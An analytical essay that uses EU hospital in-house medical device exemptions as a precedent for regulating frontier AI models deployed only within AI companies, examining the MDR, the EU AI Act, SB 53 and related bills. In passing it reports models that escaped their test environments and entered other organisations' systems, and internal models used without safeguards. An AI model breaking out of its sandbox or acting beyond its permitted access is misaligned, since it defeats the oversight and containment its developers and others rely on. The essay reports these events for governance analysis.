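# In-house medical AI exemptions as a precedent for governing internal deployment of frontier AI

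## Medical AI and frontier AI that is used but never sold

Many countries regulate medical devices, including some software, mainly at the point of sale. A company that wants to sell a program for reading scans must first show that the program meets the legal requirements. A hospital that writes a similar program for its own wards often faces lighter conditions or none, because it never sells the program. Most duties in AI rules likewise begin when a developer releases a model to customers or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use those models on their own projects before release, and some models never leave the company. Medical regulators have dealt with unsold tools for longer than AI regulators have, so their experience might be useful.

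### When software is a medical device

In the European Union, a medical device is any article, including software, that its maker intends for use on people for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. AFMPS's *Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023), a report by the Belgian medicines agency on software that hospitals write themselves, gives the full definition. It also covers injury and disability, the investigation or replacement of parts of the body, and information from tests on bodily samples, but excludes anything that works mainly as a drug does.

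Whether software meets the definition of a medical device depends on its intended purpose, not on its complexity or how it computes its answer. A weighted checklist and a neural network are both devices if their makers intend them to predict disease. A hospital's billing or archiving software is not a device, even though it handles patient data. A single module inside a larger program can also be a device.

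AFMPS inspectors found such a module in one Belgian hospital. It is part of the electronic patient record and is used in the intensive-care unit. It combines data already in the record with the patient's current vital signs and assigns the patient to a personal risk class. AFMPS did not name the hospital. It also did not report whether the module uses machine learning, but that does not affect the module's status as a device.

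The risk module is an in-house device, which is a medical device (including software) that a hospital or laboratory makes and uses itself but does not sell. Under the narrower definition in EU law, the maker must be a health institution, meaning an organisation whose main purpose is treating patients or promoting public health, and must meet a list of conditions.

### Why duties usually begin at sale

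A market trigger is a rule under which a maker's legal duties begin when it sells a product or makes it available to outsiders. There are sensible reasons for having one.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that appear when an AI system reaches outside users: the market entry itself, user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. A regulator can pick these up without the company's cooperation. A tool used only inside the company produces none of them, so outsiders have to ask the company about it or get access to it. Access may still tell the public little. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR's outside evaluators a high level of access but kept the right to redact. METR could publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but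 Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

A sale also has a date, and on that date there is a particular version that somebody can test, however often the maker changed the design beforehand. But Kwon and Casper point out that a model used internally can gradually go from an experiment to something staff rely on, without any one moment that counts as deployment. Meanwhile, staff may retrain it on the company's own data, connect it to other systems, or split it into several variants that each keep changing.

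A sale also puts strangers at risk, because the buyer did not build the product, usually cannot inspect its design, and has little idea where it is likely to fail. An organisation that uses its own tool ought to know where that tool is weak, and it bears the consequences of many of its own mistakes. That is a decent argument for not regulating a jig that a factory makes for its own use. The argument is much weaker for a hospital, because a wrong intensive-care score endangers a patient, who had no part in making the tool and quite possibly does not know it exists.

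Legislators have sometimes imposed rules that apply before a sale. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. In their view, rules for frontier AI have instead inherited the assumptions of product regulation: development finishes before deployment starts, the risk comes from outside use, and duties begin when a product enters the market.

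### Frontier models inside the company

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the model appeared more powerful than Mythos 5, then the company's strongest named model. Staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions with limited human direction. Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never intends to release.

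OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of how much work such systems do. Until June 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents write research code, monitor experimental runs and fix technical faults. People still set the priorities and often step in. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not separate released from unreleased models in these figures, so they don't show how much of the work ran on models that outsiders could not get.

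This practice is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing ...". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition. They distinguish internal deployment from development because an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and producing value, whereas one in development is not yet operational.

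Stix and colleagues use "system" in that definition to mean the trained model together with the prompts, databases and other settings around it. A company can therefore sell one version of a model while still internally deploying another, configured differently for its staff.

Kwon and Casper describe several differences between internal and released systems, including their safeguards. Before release, a developer normally trains a model to refuse harmful requests, adds content filters and restricts what customers may do. Internally, companies often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because these are more useful to researchers and the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public. Stix and colleagues add that companies have less commercial incentive to make a model safe when customers will never judge it.

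Stix and colleagues called their account speculative in April 2025 because outsiders knew so little. Developers have since published more, and the picture is less one-sided. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described automated monitoring of internal use and did not permit the model to manage access controls. OpenAI tightened its internal rules in August 2026, when early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It confined Astra to higher-security research environments, and over the following week the computing power going to Astra-class training and experiments fell by a further 59%. An internal model may refuse less than a released one and still work under supervision, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account of how good that supervision is.

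Internal access also differs from customer access. Customers reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions, change its behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper note that such an employee could make the system cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Inside the company, the system may also read private code, write new code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions being assessed, and that the company could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the routes to harm.

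The tasks also differ, and this is the sharpest contrast with the Belgian hospital. A risk score for intensive care does not help to build its successor, but Kwon and Casper's main example of internal deployment is AI research. Their other examples are analysing user behaviour with full access to personal data and using confidential information to plan business strategy. A company that uses its best model to design and train the next one is making choices that determine what it will later release, and when, so Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment.

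The time a model stays internal varies a good deal. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write that developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before a possible release. They report that Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Even then, Anthropic gave access only to a small set of outside customers.

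Some earlier gaps were longer. Stix and colleagues record that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* puts the delay for OpenAI's o1 at ten months, but mainly argues that such delays have shrunk because competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and evaluation. That is probably right about models that companies mean to sell, but it does not cover Model 2, and even a short lead can be valuable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (post reproduced in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He had a product to promote, so he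 may have overstated the gain, but the incentive he described is plausible.

Safety can be another reason to hold a model back. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies worry about models too dangerous to release. If they are right, a developer is less likely to sell a model the more dangerous it believes the model to be, so under a pure market trigger the duties are less likely ever to begin.

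### What a precedent can show

The question is what medicine's experience with unsold tools shows about the risks that rules miss when they apply only to products placed on the market. Medical device law does not bind anyone who writes or enforces rules for frontier AI, so "precedent" here is used loosely to mean an example, which people can use to argue for quite different things.

One use of the precedent is to show that institutions can assess and document tools they never sell, and that a regulator can check whether they have done so. Showing this requires evidence from compliance and inspections, because a rule can exist without being followed. AFMPS found that the hospitals it visited knew little or nothing of the conditions for the exemption. A similar duty might be easier for frontier developers to meet, since they are fewer than hospitals and have far more software expertise than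 many hospitals do, but their systems are much harder for an inspector to understand.

Showing that a danger is real requires a different kind of evidence, above all cases in which an unsold tool harmed someone or nearly did. If nobody had a duty to report such cases, finding only a few would be weak evidence of safety. Many cases would establish a danger to patients, but they would be relevant to coding agents only if the same cause applied, for example if people tend to test tools too lightly when they build them for their own use.

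Whether starting legal duties at sale is principled depends on the reason for drawing the line there. Inspections and injury counts can't supply that reason, because they bear only on whether a rule is workable and how serious the danger is. The hospital exemption rests partly on patient need, since a hospital has to justify why no equivalent device on the market would serve its particular group of patients. That reason offers little support to a company that keeps a model to itself for commercial advantage. If the exemption rests instead on the idea that a maker understands its own tool and bears the consequences of using it, a frontier developer could claim the same treatment with some force, provided that the consequences stay inside the company.

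## When a law counts a tool as being in use

Whether an in-house tool carries legal duties depends largely on how the statute defines when its use begins. European device law has had two rules on this, and the change between them is a useful guide to the AI texts.

### Device law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Medical Devices Directive of 1993 applied once somebody placed a device on the market or put it into service. Authorities generally did not regard a hospital as doing either when it made a device for its own patients, so the directive imposed no duties on the hospital, although some countries added national rules. The 1998 directive on diagnostic tests explicitly excluded devices "manufactured and used only within the same health institution" and on or near the premises where they were made.

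In 2017 the EU replaced the directives with the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which reversed the default. Under Article 5(4) of the MDR, devices that health institutions make and use themselves "shall be considered as having been put into service". Article 5(5) then exempts the institution from most of the Regulation if it meets a list of conditions.

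The difference matters most when a hospital fails to meet the conditions. Under the directives, a badly documented risk score was lawful because no device rule applied to it. Under the MDR, a hospital that breaks a condition loses the exemption and takes on the same obligations as any manufacturer, including conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements before its sale or use. The hospital must be able to show that it qualifies, and an inspector can check it against the conditions. When the Belgian medicines agency found that hospitals knew little about the conditions, it was reporting a breach of legal requirements that did not exist under the directives.

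The MDR also applies to some tools that their makers never supply to anyone. Under Article 6(2), a company that uses a device commercially to provide an online diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the Union must comply, even if it has not placed the device on the market. A company can't avoid the rules by keeping its diagnostic software on its own servers and selling only the results to people in the Union.

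In the United States, the usual check on a new device is premarket notification, a report the maker sends to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least ninety days before "commercial distribution". FDA regulations define that term as distributing a device held or offered for sale, and exclude transfers within one corporate group. The duty to notify also applies only to people who must register with the FDA. Federal law, 21 U.S.C. 360(g), exempts licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices "solely for use in the course of their professional practice". The matching regulation, 21 CFR 807.65, names physicians, dentists and optometrists.

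An exempt practitioner's device still legally counts as a device, and the FDA keeps its other powers over it. But the practitioner has no list of conditions to meet, and the FDA will not normally learn that the device exists. The exemption's wording fits a dentist who alters an instrument better than a hospital group whose software department builds a risk score for forty wards.

### Four routes into the EU AI Act

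The EU AI Act of 2024 uses terms from product law but applies them differently to AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built around them, the clause includes only placing on the market.

The Act's heaviest duties on systems apply to uses that it lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and building AI models is not on the list. General-purpose models capable enough to be classed as systemic-risk carry extra duties to assess and reduce large-scale dangers. An internal coding agent could therefore be a covered system but carry few duties, unless the Act also covers the model inside it.

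The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, examines four ways the Act might still cover it.

The own-use route is the most direct. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", and it makes no difference where the provider is based. The Act leaves "supply" undefined, but Pistillo infers from other EU product laws that it means making available. On that reading, a developer that opens an internal agent to its staff in Dublin would have put it into service. One objection is that the Act ties a system's intended purpose to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which an internal tool may lack. Pistillo replies that if the provider intends to use the system internally, that is its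 intended purpose. The territorial limit is a harder problem, because nobody has settled what "in the Union" requires and a developer could keep the agent from its European staff.

The market route stretches "placing on the market" to cover internal use. The Act defines making available on the market as supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays. The Commission's general guide to product law takes commercial activity to mean providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". Pistillo concludes that a company might place a system on the market by using it in its own business. He admits that this is not the natural meaning of the phrase, and that it would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into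 service. The second point is a serious objection because the legislators used both terms.

The deployer route relies on Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers located in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under its own authority, so an employee in Paris who works with an internal agent built in California could bring the company within the Act. But Pistillo notes in a footnote that the Commission, in guidelines on another part of the Act, interprets "use" as use after a system has reached the market or gone into service. If that interpretation also applies here, the deployer route works only where the own-use or market route already does.

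Under the output route, Article 2(1)(c) of the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if somebody uses the system's output inside it, even if the company has no European users. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff, who then use them. The provision's limits are unclear. Read literally, it might cover any internal system that had contributed a line of code to a product used in Europe. Recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, which would exclude some of these cases but probably not Pistillo's example.

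### The model inside the system

All four routes bring an AI system under the Act, but the systemic-risk duties apply to models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which cannot override them. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model can do little inside a company until staff connect it to code, computing power and tools, so almost any model in serious internal use would be part of a system, and on this reading the Act would cover it.

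Pistillo also argues from consequences. If the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover internal systems that run on narrower, weaker models but miss the most capable ones. That odd result counts against this reading but doesn't rule it out, since legislators sometimes do write laws with odd results.

The strongest opposing text is in the same recital. The duties on models should "in any case" not apply to a provider's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to supplying outsiders with a product or service, and people's rights are not affected. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because the words "in any case" suggest that it prevails over the rest of the recital. Article 3(63) is a further obstacle because it excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model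 any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) state the carve-out in reverse. Their examples of placing a model on the market include a company's use of a model in its own operations, where that use is "essential" to supplying outsiders with a product or service, or affects people's rights in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support the market route but quotes only the words "used for internal processes", which makes the example sound broader than it is. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it also says that it will base its enforcement on them.

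So the Commission accepts that a company can trigger the model duties without releasing anything, and the remaining dispute is over what counts as "essential". A model that screens every transaction in a paid service clearly qualifies, but the case is harder for a model that helps design next year's product, because the company could keep supplying this year's product without it. The argument for coverage gets stronger as a company depends more on its agents. By August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for far more hours than its human researchers worked, which makes it hard to argue that the company could supply its products just as well without them. The guidelines do not address AI research specifically.

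The guidelines also leave open what providers owe during development, before a model reaches the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the AI Office was supposed to clarify this and that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The EU's Code of Practice, which several developers have signed, does call for developers to assess risks over a model's whole life, including before release. That helps with a model on its way to customers, but much less with one like Anthropic's Model 2, because the Act defines a provider partly by its placing something on the market, and the developer can argue that it has not done so with this model.

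Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. She raises the question because of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which, by OpenAI's account, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. "May" seems about right, because the own-use route is good enough for systems that European staff use, but extending it from systems to models depends on a recital that supports both readings.

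### Where research ends and use begins

Developers can also argue in their defence that their internal work is research. Two exclusions in the Act are relevant to this argument, and they serve different purposes.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo argues that this does not exempt internal deployment, because an internally deployed system is already in service. On his reading, the exclusion would cover training a model and end when staff start to rely on it. He concedes that it is unclear which of the earlier stages the exclusion covers.

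Article 2(6) permanently excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific ...". The word "sole" alone should rule out a general model that also writes marketing copy. Recital 25 adds that any other system remains subject to the Act even if people use it for research, and it mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. Kwon and Casper likewise think that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models is product-oriented and should not qualify for the exclusion.

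The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from product and process research. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can go up to full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from this distinction, scale and purpose. A small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the failure would count as scientific. So would a model built for interpretability research, which studies how a network computes its answers. Work on getting more out of the company's processors would count as product research.

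The scale test is weak, as Pistillo partly recognises. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, is scientific research on an enormous scale. If analogies with other EU laws are allowed, the General Data Protection Regulation helps him less, because its recitals interpret scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, which fairly describes what a frontier laboratory does. The purpose test is better, but a company may not know in advance what it will use a result for. An internal model might produce a new training method that could be published as science, and the company might then adopt it for its next product.

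Article 2(6) also leaves unclear what has to be "specifically developed", because it refers to "AI systems or AI models". A company could put a general-purpose model inside a system built specifically for research. Pistillo notes that the "or" might exempt both the system and the model, even though the model was never specific to research.

Companies will choose the label that suits them where the text lets them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and evasion of the Act. Its taxonomy includes staying outside the Act's scope and fitting within an exemption. Academics may instead struggle to claim an exemption. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act was not drafted with AI researchers' common practice of publishing their work on platforms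 such as GitHub alongside their papers in mind. A university group that shares its model openly could thus have a weaker claim to the research exclusions than a company that shares nothing.

### The American AI texts

American legislators have mostly avoided these puzzles by defining deployment narrowly and addressing internal use separately. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Under these definitions, a company that uses a model only internally has not deployed it and does not have to publish a transparency report.

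Both statutes then expressly name internal use and attach other duties to it, chiefly risk assessment and confidential summaries to the state, so a regulator does not have to argue over whether a company can "supply" a system to itself. But developers must review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines "extensively". It could refer to hours of use, the number of staff, how deeply the model is connected to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. This is the main American example of what they call scope ambiguity, the first of three gaps they find in rules on internal deployment. RAISE also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

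The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines covered developers broadly but deployment narrowly. A covered developer is anyone who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and it must hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company that trained a very large model purely to automate its own research would arguably have to take part in the evaluation programme, but the ban could not apply to it while the model stayed in-house.

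The MDR counts internal use as use and then grants an exemption that the maker can lose. None of the other texts does quite the same. SB 53 and RAISE keep internal use out of the main definition and add a smaller set of duties for it. A California developer that neglects those duties therefore faces penalties, but does not become subject to the rules on released models as a result.

### Three hard cases

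Suppose a developer uses a model only to train its successor. Device law has no close equivalent, since software that only helps to write other software has no medical purpose and is not a device. Under the AI Act, the system around the model is in service if European staff use it, and the scientific exclusion should not apply, because the successor is meant to be a product. The duties on the model are much less certain. The developer will argue that this is development work before market placement, which falls within the research exclusion in Article 3(63), and that customers do not need the process for the products they have now. Pistillo would have to reply that the model counts as placed on the market as soon as it goes into service inside a system, so the research exclusion no longer applies. That reply works only if "purely internal processes" is read narrowly. SB 53 covers the case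 more clearly. The developer has not deployed the model, but a model that does most of the work on its successor is surely in extensive internal use, whatever the lower limit of "extensively" turns out to be.

A model under safety testing seems a simpler case, because most of the texts make some allowance for testing. The MDR's definition of "putting into service" excludes investigational devices, though separate rules govern clinical investigations on patients. SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes access that a developer gives a third party mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The test in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is custody, so giving an outside evaluator a copy of the weights might trigger the bill, while letting the evaluator work on the developer's own servers perhaps would not.

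The first enforcement dispute under the AI Act is about testing. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and entered other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent which escaped during development had been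 put into service.

Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording, because neither "placing on the market" nor "putting into service" depends on a system's effects, and an escape is not a supply to anyone. But the Commission has other arguments. Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions, and a test with a live internet connection might count as that, even if the developer intended a simulation. The exclusion also covers only testing done before a system goes into service. If staff were already using the model for their work, then on Pistillo's reading it was in service, and the exclusion would not cover a later test. The outcome therefore depends on facts about internal use that the companies hold. A court may get to consider those facts. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could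 open formal proceedings as early as December 2026.

The last case is a hospital that writes software for monitoring its patients, who enter their symptoms and blood pressure from home. The exemption in Article 5(5) is for devices "manufactured and used only within health institutions". It is more sensible to interpret "used" by asking who uses the result. If the word referred instead to where somebody operates the software, the hospital would lose the exemption as soon as a patient logged in from home. When nurses on the ward read the data and decide what to do, the patient is supplying information much as he would over the telephone. But if the software itself tells the patient to change a dose, he is using it for its medical purpose outside the hospital. The hospital would then have trouble claiming that the tool is purely in-house, and if the service is commercial, Article 6(2) may apply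 as well.

AI companies have a similar problem. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan for the model Grok to read every post on his social network and watch more than 100 million videos a day to match users with content. Users supply the data and receive the recommendations, but they don't get access to the model for this purpose. Under SB 53, this is probably internal use because no third party has the model itself, but under the Commission's guidelines it looks like placing the model on the market because the ranking is essential to a service that outsiders receive.

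## What a hospital must do to qualify for the exemption

Article 5(5) of the MDR exempts a hospital from most of a commercial manufacturer's duties if it meets a list of conditions. The law does not define several terms in those conditions, such as "appropriate" and "industrial scale". The main official guide to interpreting them is *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents all the member states and is chaired by the European Commission. The guidance is not binding, but it is meant to get national authorities to apply the article in the same way, so a hospital that ignores it takes a risk. It is being revised, and the Council of European Dentists' *Template for comments* (2025) responds to a draft of the revision. The European Commission's *Guidance* page lists the January 2023 version as current.

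### What the exemption waives

Suppose a company wanted to sell the Belgian intensive-care module that assigns patients to risk classes. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to check products, must assess such devices before sale. The company can then attach the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. It must also enter the product in a European database and report serious incidents to the authorities.

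A hospital that makes the same module for its own wards does none of this. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, confirms that no notified body takes part in the conformity assessment of an in-house device. Certification to ISO 13485, the quality standard for device makers, is voluntary. On a plain reading, the hospital is also exempt from the formal clinical evaluation that the MDR requires of manufacturers. For incident reporting, MDCG refers hospitals to their national law, which may or may not require it.

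Nobody outside the hospital has to examine the module before staff first use it on a patient. The hospital must still meet the MDR's safety standard and keep records that the national authority can later use to check whether it did.

### Safety requirements and quality management

In-house devices must meet all the relevant "general safety and performance requirements" in Annex I of the MDR. These requirements prevent a hospital from treating patients with a tool that would be too dangerous to sell. The hospital must run a risk management process for as long as the device is in use, show that the device performs as intended, and give users the instructions they need. MDCG points out that the risks include use error. For the intensive-care score, a loose sensor might produce a falsely low risk class, or a nurse might take a low class as a reason to skip a check. The hospital must anticipate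 and address both.

A hospital may declare that its device does not fully meet some of the applicable requirements, provided that it says which ones and gives a reasoned justification. A company seeking a CE mark normally doesn't have this option.

The hospital must also make and use the device under an "appropriate" quality management system, which is a set of written procedures and responsibilities. This guards against a common problem with home-made software, where only the doctor or programmer who maintains it knows how it works. MDCG suggests that hospitals use the MDR's list of quality management requirements for commercial manufacturers as a guide. The system only has to cover the parts of the hospital involved in making, modifying and using the device. For the risk score, someone would have to be responsible for the module, approve changes to it and know which version was used for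 which patients, so that the hospital could find those patients if a version turned out to be faulty.

Under the IVDR, which covers diagnostic tests, the hospital's laboratory must also comply with EN ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG warns that following the standard is not enough by itself, because it does not cover manufacturing a device.

In both cases the hospital checks its own work first. The national authority may then ask for information or inspect, but the MDR does not require it to do either on a schedule.

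### The need for an in-house device

The hospital must justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance. This condition limits how many patients depend on a tool that no outsider has assessed when an assessed one would meet their needs.

MDCG defines the target patient group as patients who share a disease, condition or characteristic and could benefit from the device. In one of its examples, a hospital treats children, but the marketed hormone tests are only for adults, whose normal levels differ. In another, the usual commercial oestradiol tests are not sensitive enough for women with breast cancer who take aromatase inhibitors. The hospital has to search the market for an equivalent device before it first makes its own, and keep monitoring the market afterwards. It can use technical, biological or clinical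 differences to show that a marketed product is not equivalent.

The hospital would need to make an argument of this kind for the Belgian module. If the unit mainly treated burns patients, for example, the hospital might show that the commercial scores were designed for general intensive care and did poorly at ranking its own patients. It would be harder to justify the module on convenience alone, because it already ran inside the patient record. Saving the licence fee would not be enough, because MDCG excludes devices that hospitals make purely for economic reasons. Hardian Health's *Health Institution Exemptions for SaMD in Great Britain*, a consultancy's guide to medical software, also says cost is not a valid justification.

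The authority sees this justification only if it asks. The IVDR contains the same condition, but EU legislators postponed parts of its Article 5(5), so laboratories have had longer to prepare.

### What the hospital must write down and publish

For every in-house device under the MDR, the hospital must document the manufacturing facility, the manufacturing process, the design, the performance data and the intended purpose. The documents must be detailed enough for the authority to establish whether the device meets the requirements of Annex I. Without them, an inspector would have to rely on what staff say, which is weak evidence about software whose original developers may have left. Under the IVDR, this duty covers only class D tests, the highest-risk class, unless national law extends it.

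MDCG wrote its description of this file mainly with physical products in mind. It mentions raw materials and production equipment, though it also covers software development. For the risk score, the "facility" would presumably be the development environment and the servers, and the process would be how the team selected patient records, built the score, tested it and released it. The design section would identify the inputs and explain how the module turns them into a risk class, and the performance data would show how often patients in each class deteriorated. The hospital must also ensure that it makes the device according to this documentation, so the version running on the ward has to be the one described in the file.

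The hospital must publish a declaration with its name and address, enough detail to identify each device, and a statement that the devices meet the requirements in Annex I or an explanation of where they don't. MDCG's template has a row for each device with its risk class and intended purpose. Outsiders would not otherwise know about a tool that isn't sold, and the declaration gives them something to check. A company with a competing product could read it and complain that the hospital did not need to make its own. But the EU rules do not require the hospital to send the declaration to the authority, and MDCG leaves any duty to notify the authority of a new device to national law.

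If the authority asks, the hospital must explain how it uses the device and justify making, modifying and using it. Once the device is in routine use, the authority can also ask about performance, complaints, incidents and corrections. Member states may inspect hospitals and restrict or prohibit particular types of in-house device.

Finally, the hospital must review its experience from clinical use and take all necessary corrective action. This covers failures that testing missed or that appeared later, such as a score that becomes less accurate after the unit changes its treatment protocol. MDCG recommends a documented procedure for collecting performance data and handling incidents. Again, no one outside the hospital checks whether it follows the procedure until an inspection.

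### Events that end the exemption

A hospital may not transfer an in-house device to another legal entity, probably because the recipient, like a buyer, would not know the tool's weaknesses. If a second hospital is a separate legal entity, the exemption ends when that hospital starts using the risk score, even if it pays nothing. Hospitals in different towns can form one legal entity if they share an organiser and a quality system. One building can also house several entities.

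The hospitals can still share knowledge. MDCG does not regard a written procedure for making a device as a device, so the first hospital could explain how it built the score and the second could build its own, under its own exemption and justification. It is less clear whether the "procedure" can include the source code and the trained model, since the second hospital would then have practically received the device. A Commission proposal of December 2025, which LabMed sets out beside the current text, would permit some transfers between health institutions.

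Selling the score has a simpler result. The hospital becomes an ordinary manufacturer and must have the product assessed before it sells it.

A hospital does not immediately lose the exemption when an equivalent product comes onto the market. MDCG treats the original justification as still valid for the time when the hospital started making the device, but expects the hospital to review it. If the new product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin moving to it. MDCG sets no deadline. This is sensible for an intensive-care unit, where changing software in a hurry can be dangerous, but it also allows a reluctant hospital to delay for a long time.

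The exemption also excludes manufacture on an industrial scale, so a hospital cannot mass-produce devices without meeting a manufacturer's obligations. MDCG considers the volume of production, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says that a hospital should not make more devices than it needs. The number of units is a poor measure of scale for software, because one installation can serve the whole hospital. MDCG also says that testing a large number of specimens does not automatically make a laboratory's test industrial. The same reasoning would allow a hospital to use a score on thousands of its own patients.

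A hospital can also lose the exemption if patients use the device at home. MDCG takes the stricter view of whether the home-monitoring software discussed earlier is used within the hospital. It lists applications in which patients enter data outside the hospital for a professional to use as an example of devices that are not in-house. A court could disagree, but a hospital planning such a service should expect its authority to follow the guidance.

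### What retraining does to the file

The MDCG guidance does not mention retraining, but its general rules cover it reasonably well. Under those rules, hospitals should evaluate and document critical changes, keep the documentation up to date, and be able to justify to the authority any modifications they make.

Suppose the risk score is a machine-learning model and the hospital retrains it on two more years of patient records. The inputs and intended purpose stay the same, but the performance data in the file are now for a model the hospital no longer uses. The hospital would need to record why it retrained the model and on which data, test the new version on patients whose records it did not use for training, and compare the results with the old version's. It should also repeat the risk analysis, because a model can improve on average while getting worse for a small group of patients. If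 the hospital justified using its own model over marketed products by showing that it performed better, it has to make that comparison again. The public declaration may not need to change, provided that it still identifies the device correctly and the new version meets the same requirements.

The hospital must update the file before staff start using the retrained model. Otherwise, it is no longer making the device in accordance with its documentation, as the exemption requires. A hospital using a model that updates itself continuously would almost always be in breach of this condition, unless the file described in advance what could change and within what limits.

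According to Hogan Lovells' *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, commercial makers of AI devices can specify future changes at the initial conformity assessment, and changes within that plan then don't count as substantial modifications under the AI Act. A hospital could write a similar plan, but no notified body would assess it. The hospital can therefore correct a deteriorating model as soon as its own staff are satisfied with the fix, which benefits patients if the staff test it properly.

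### Whether an in-house AI device is high-risk under the AI Act

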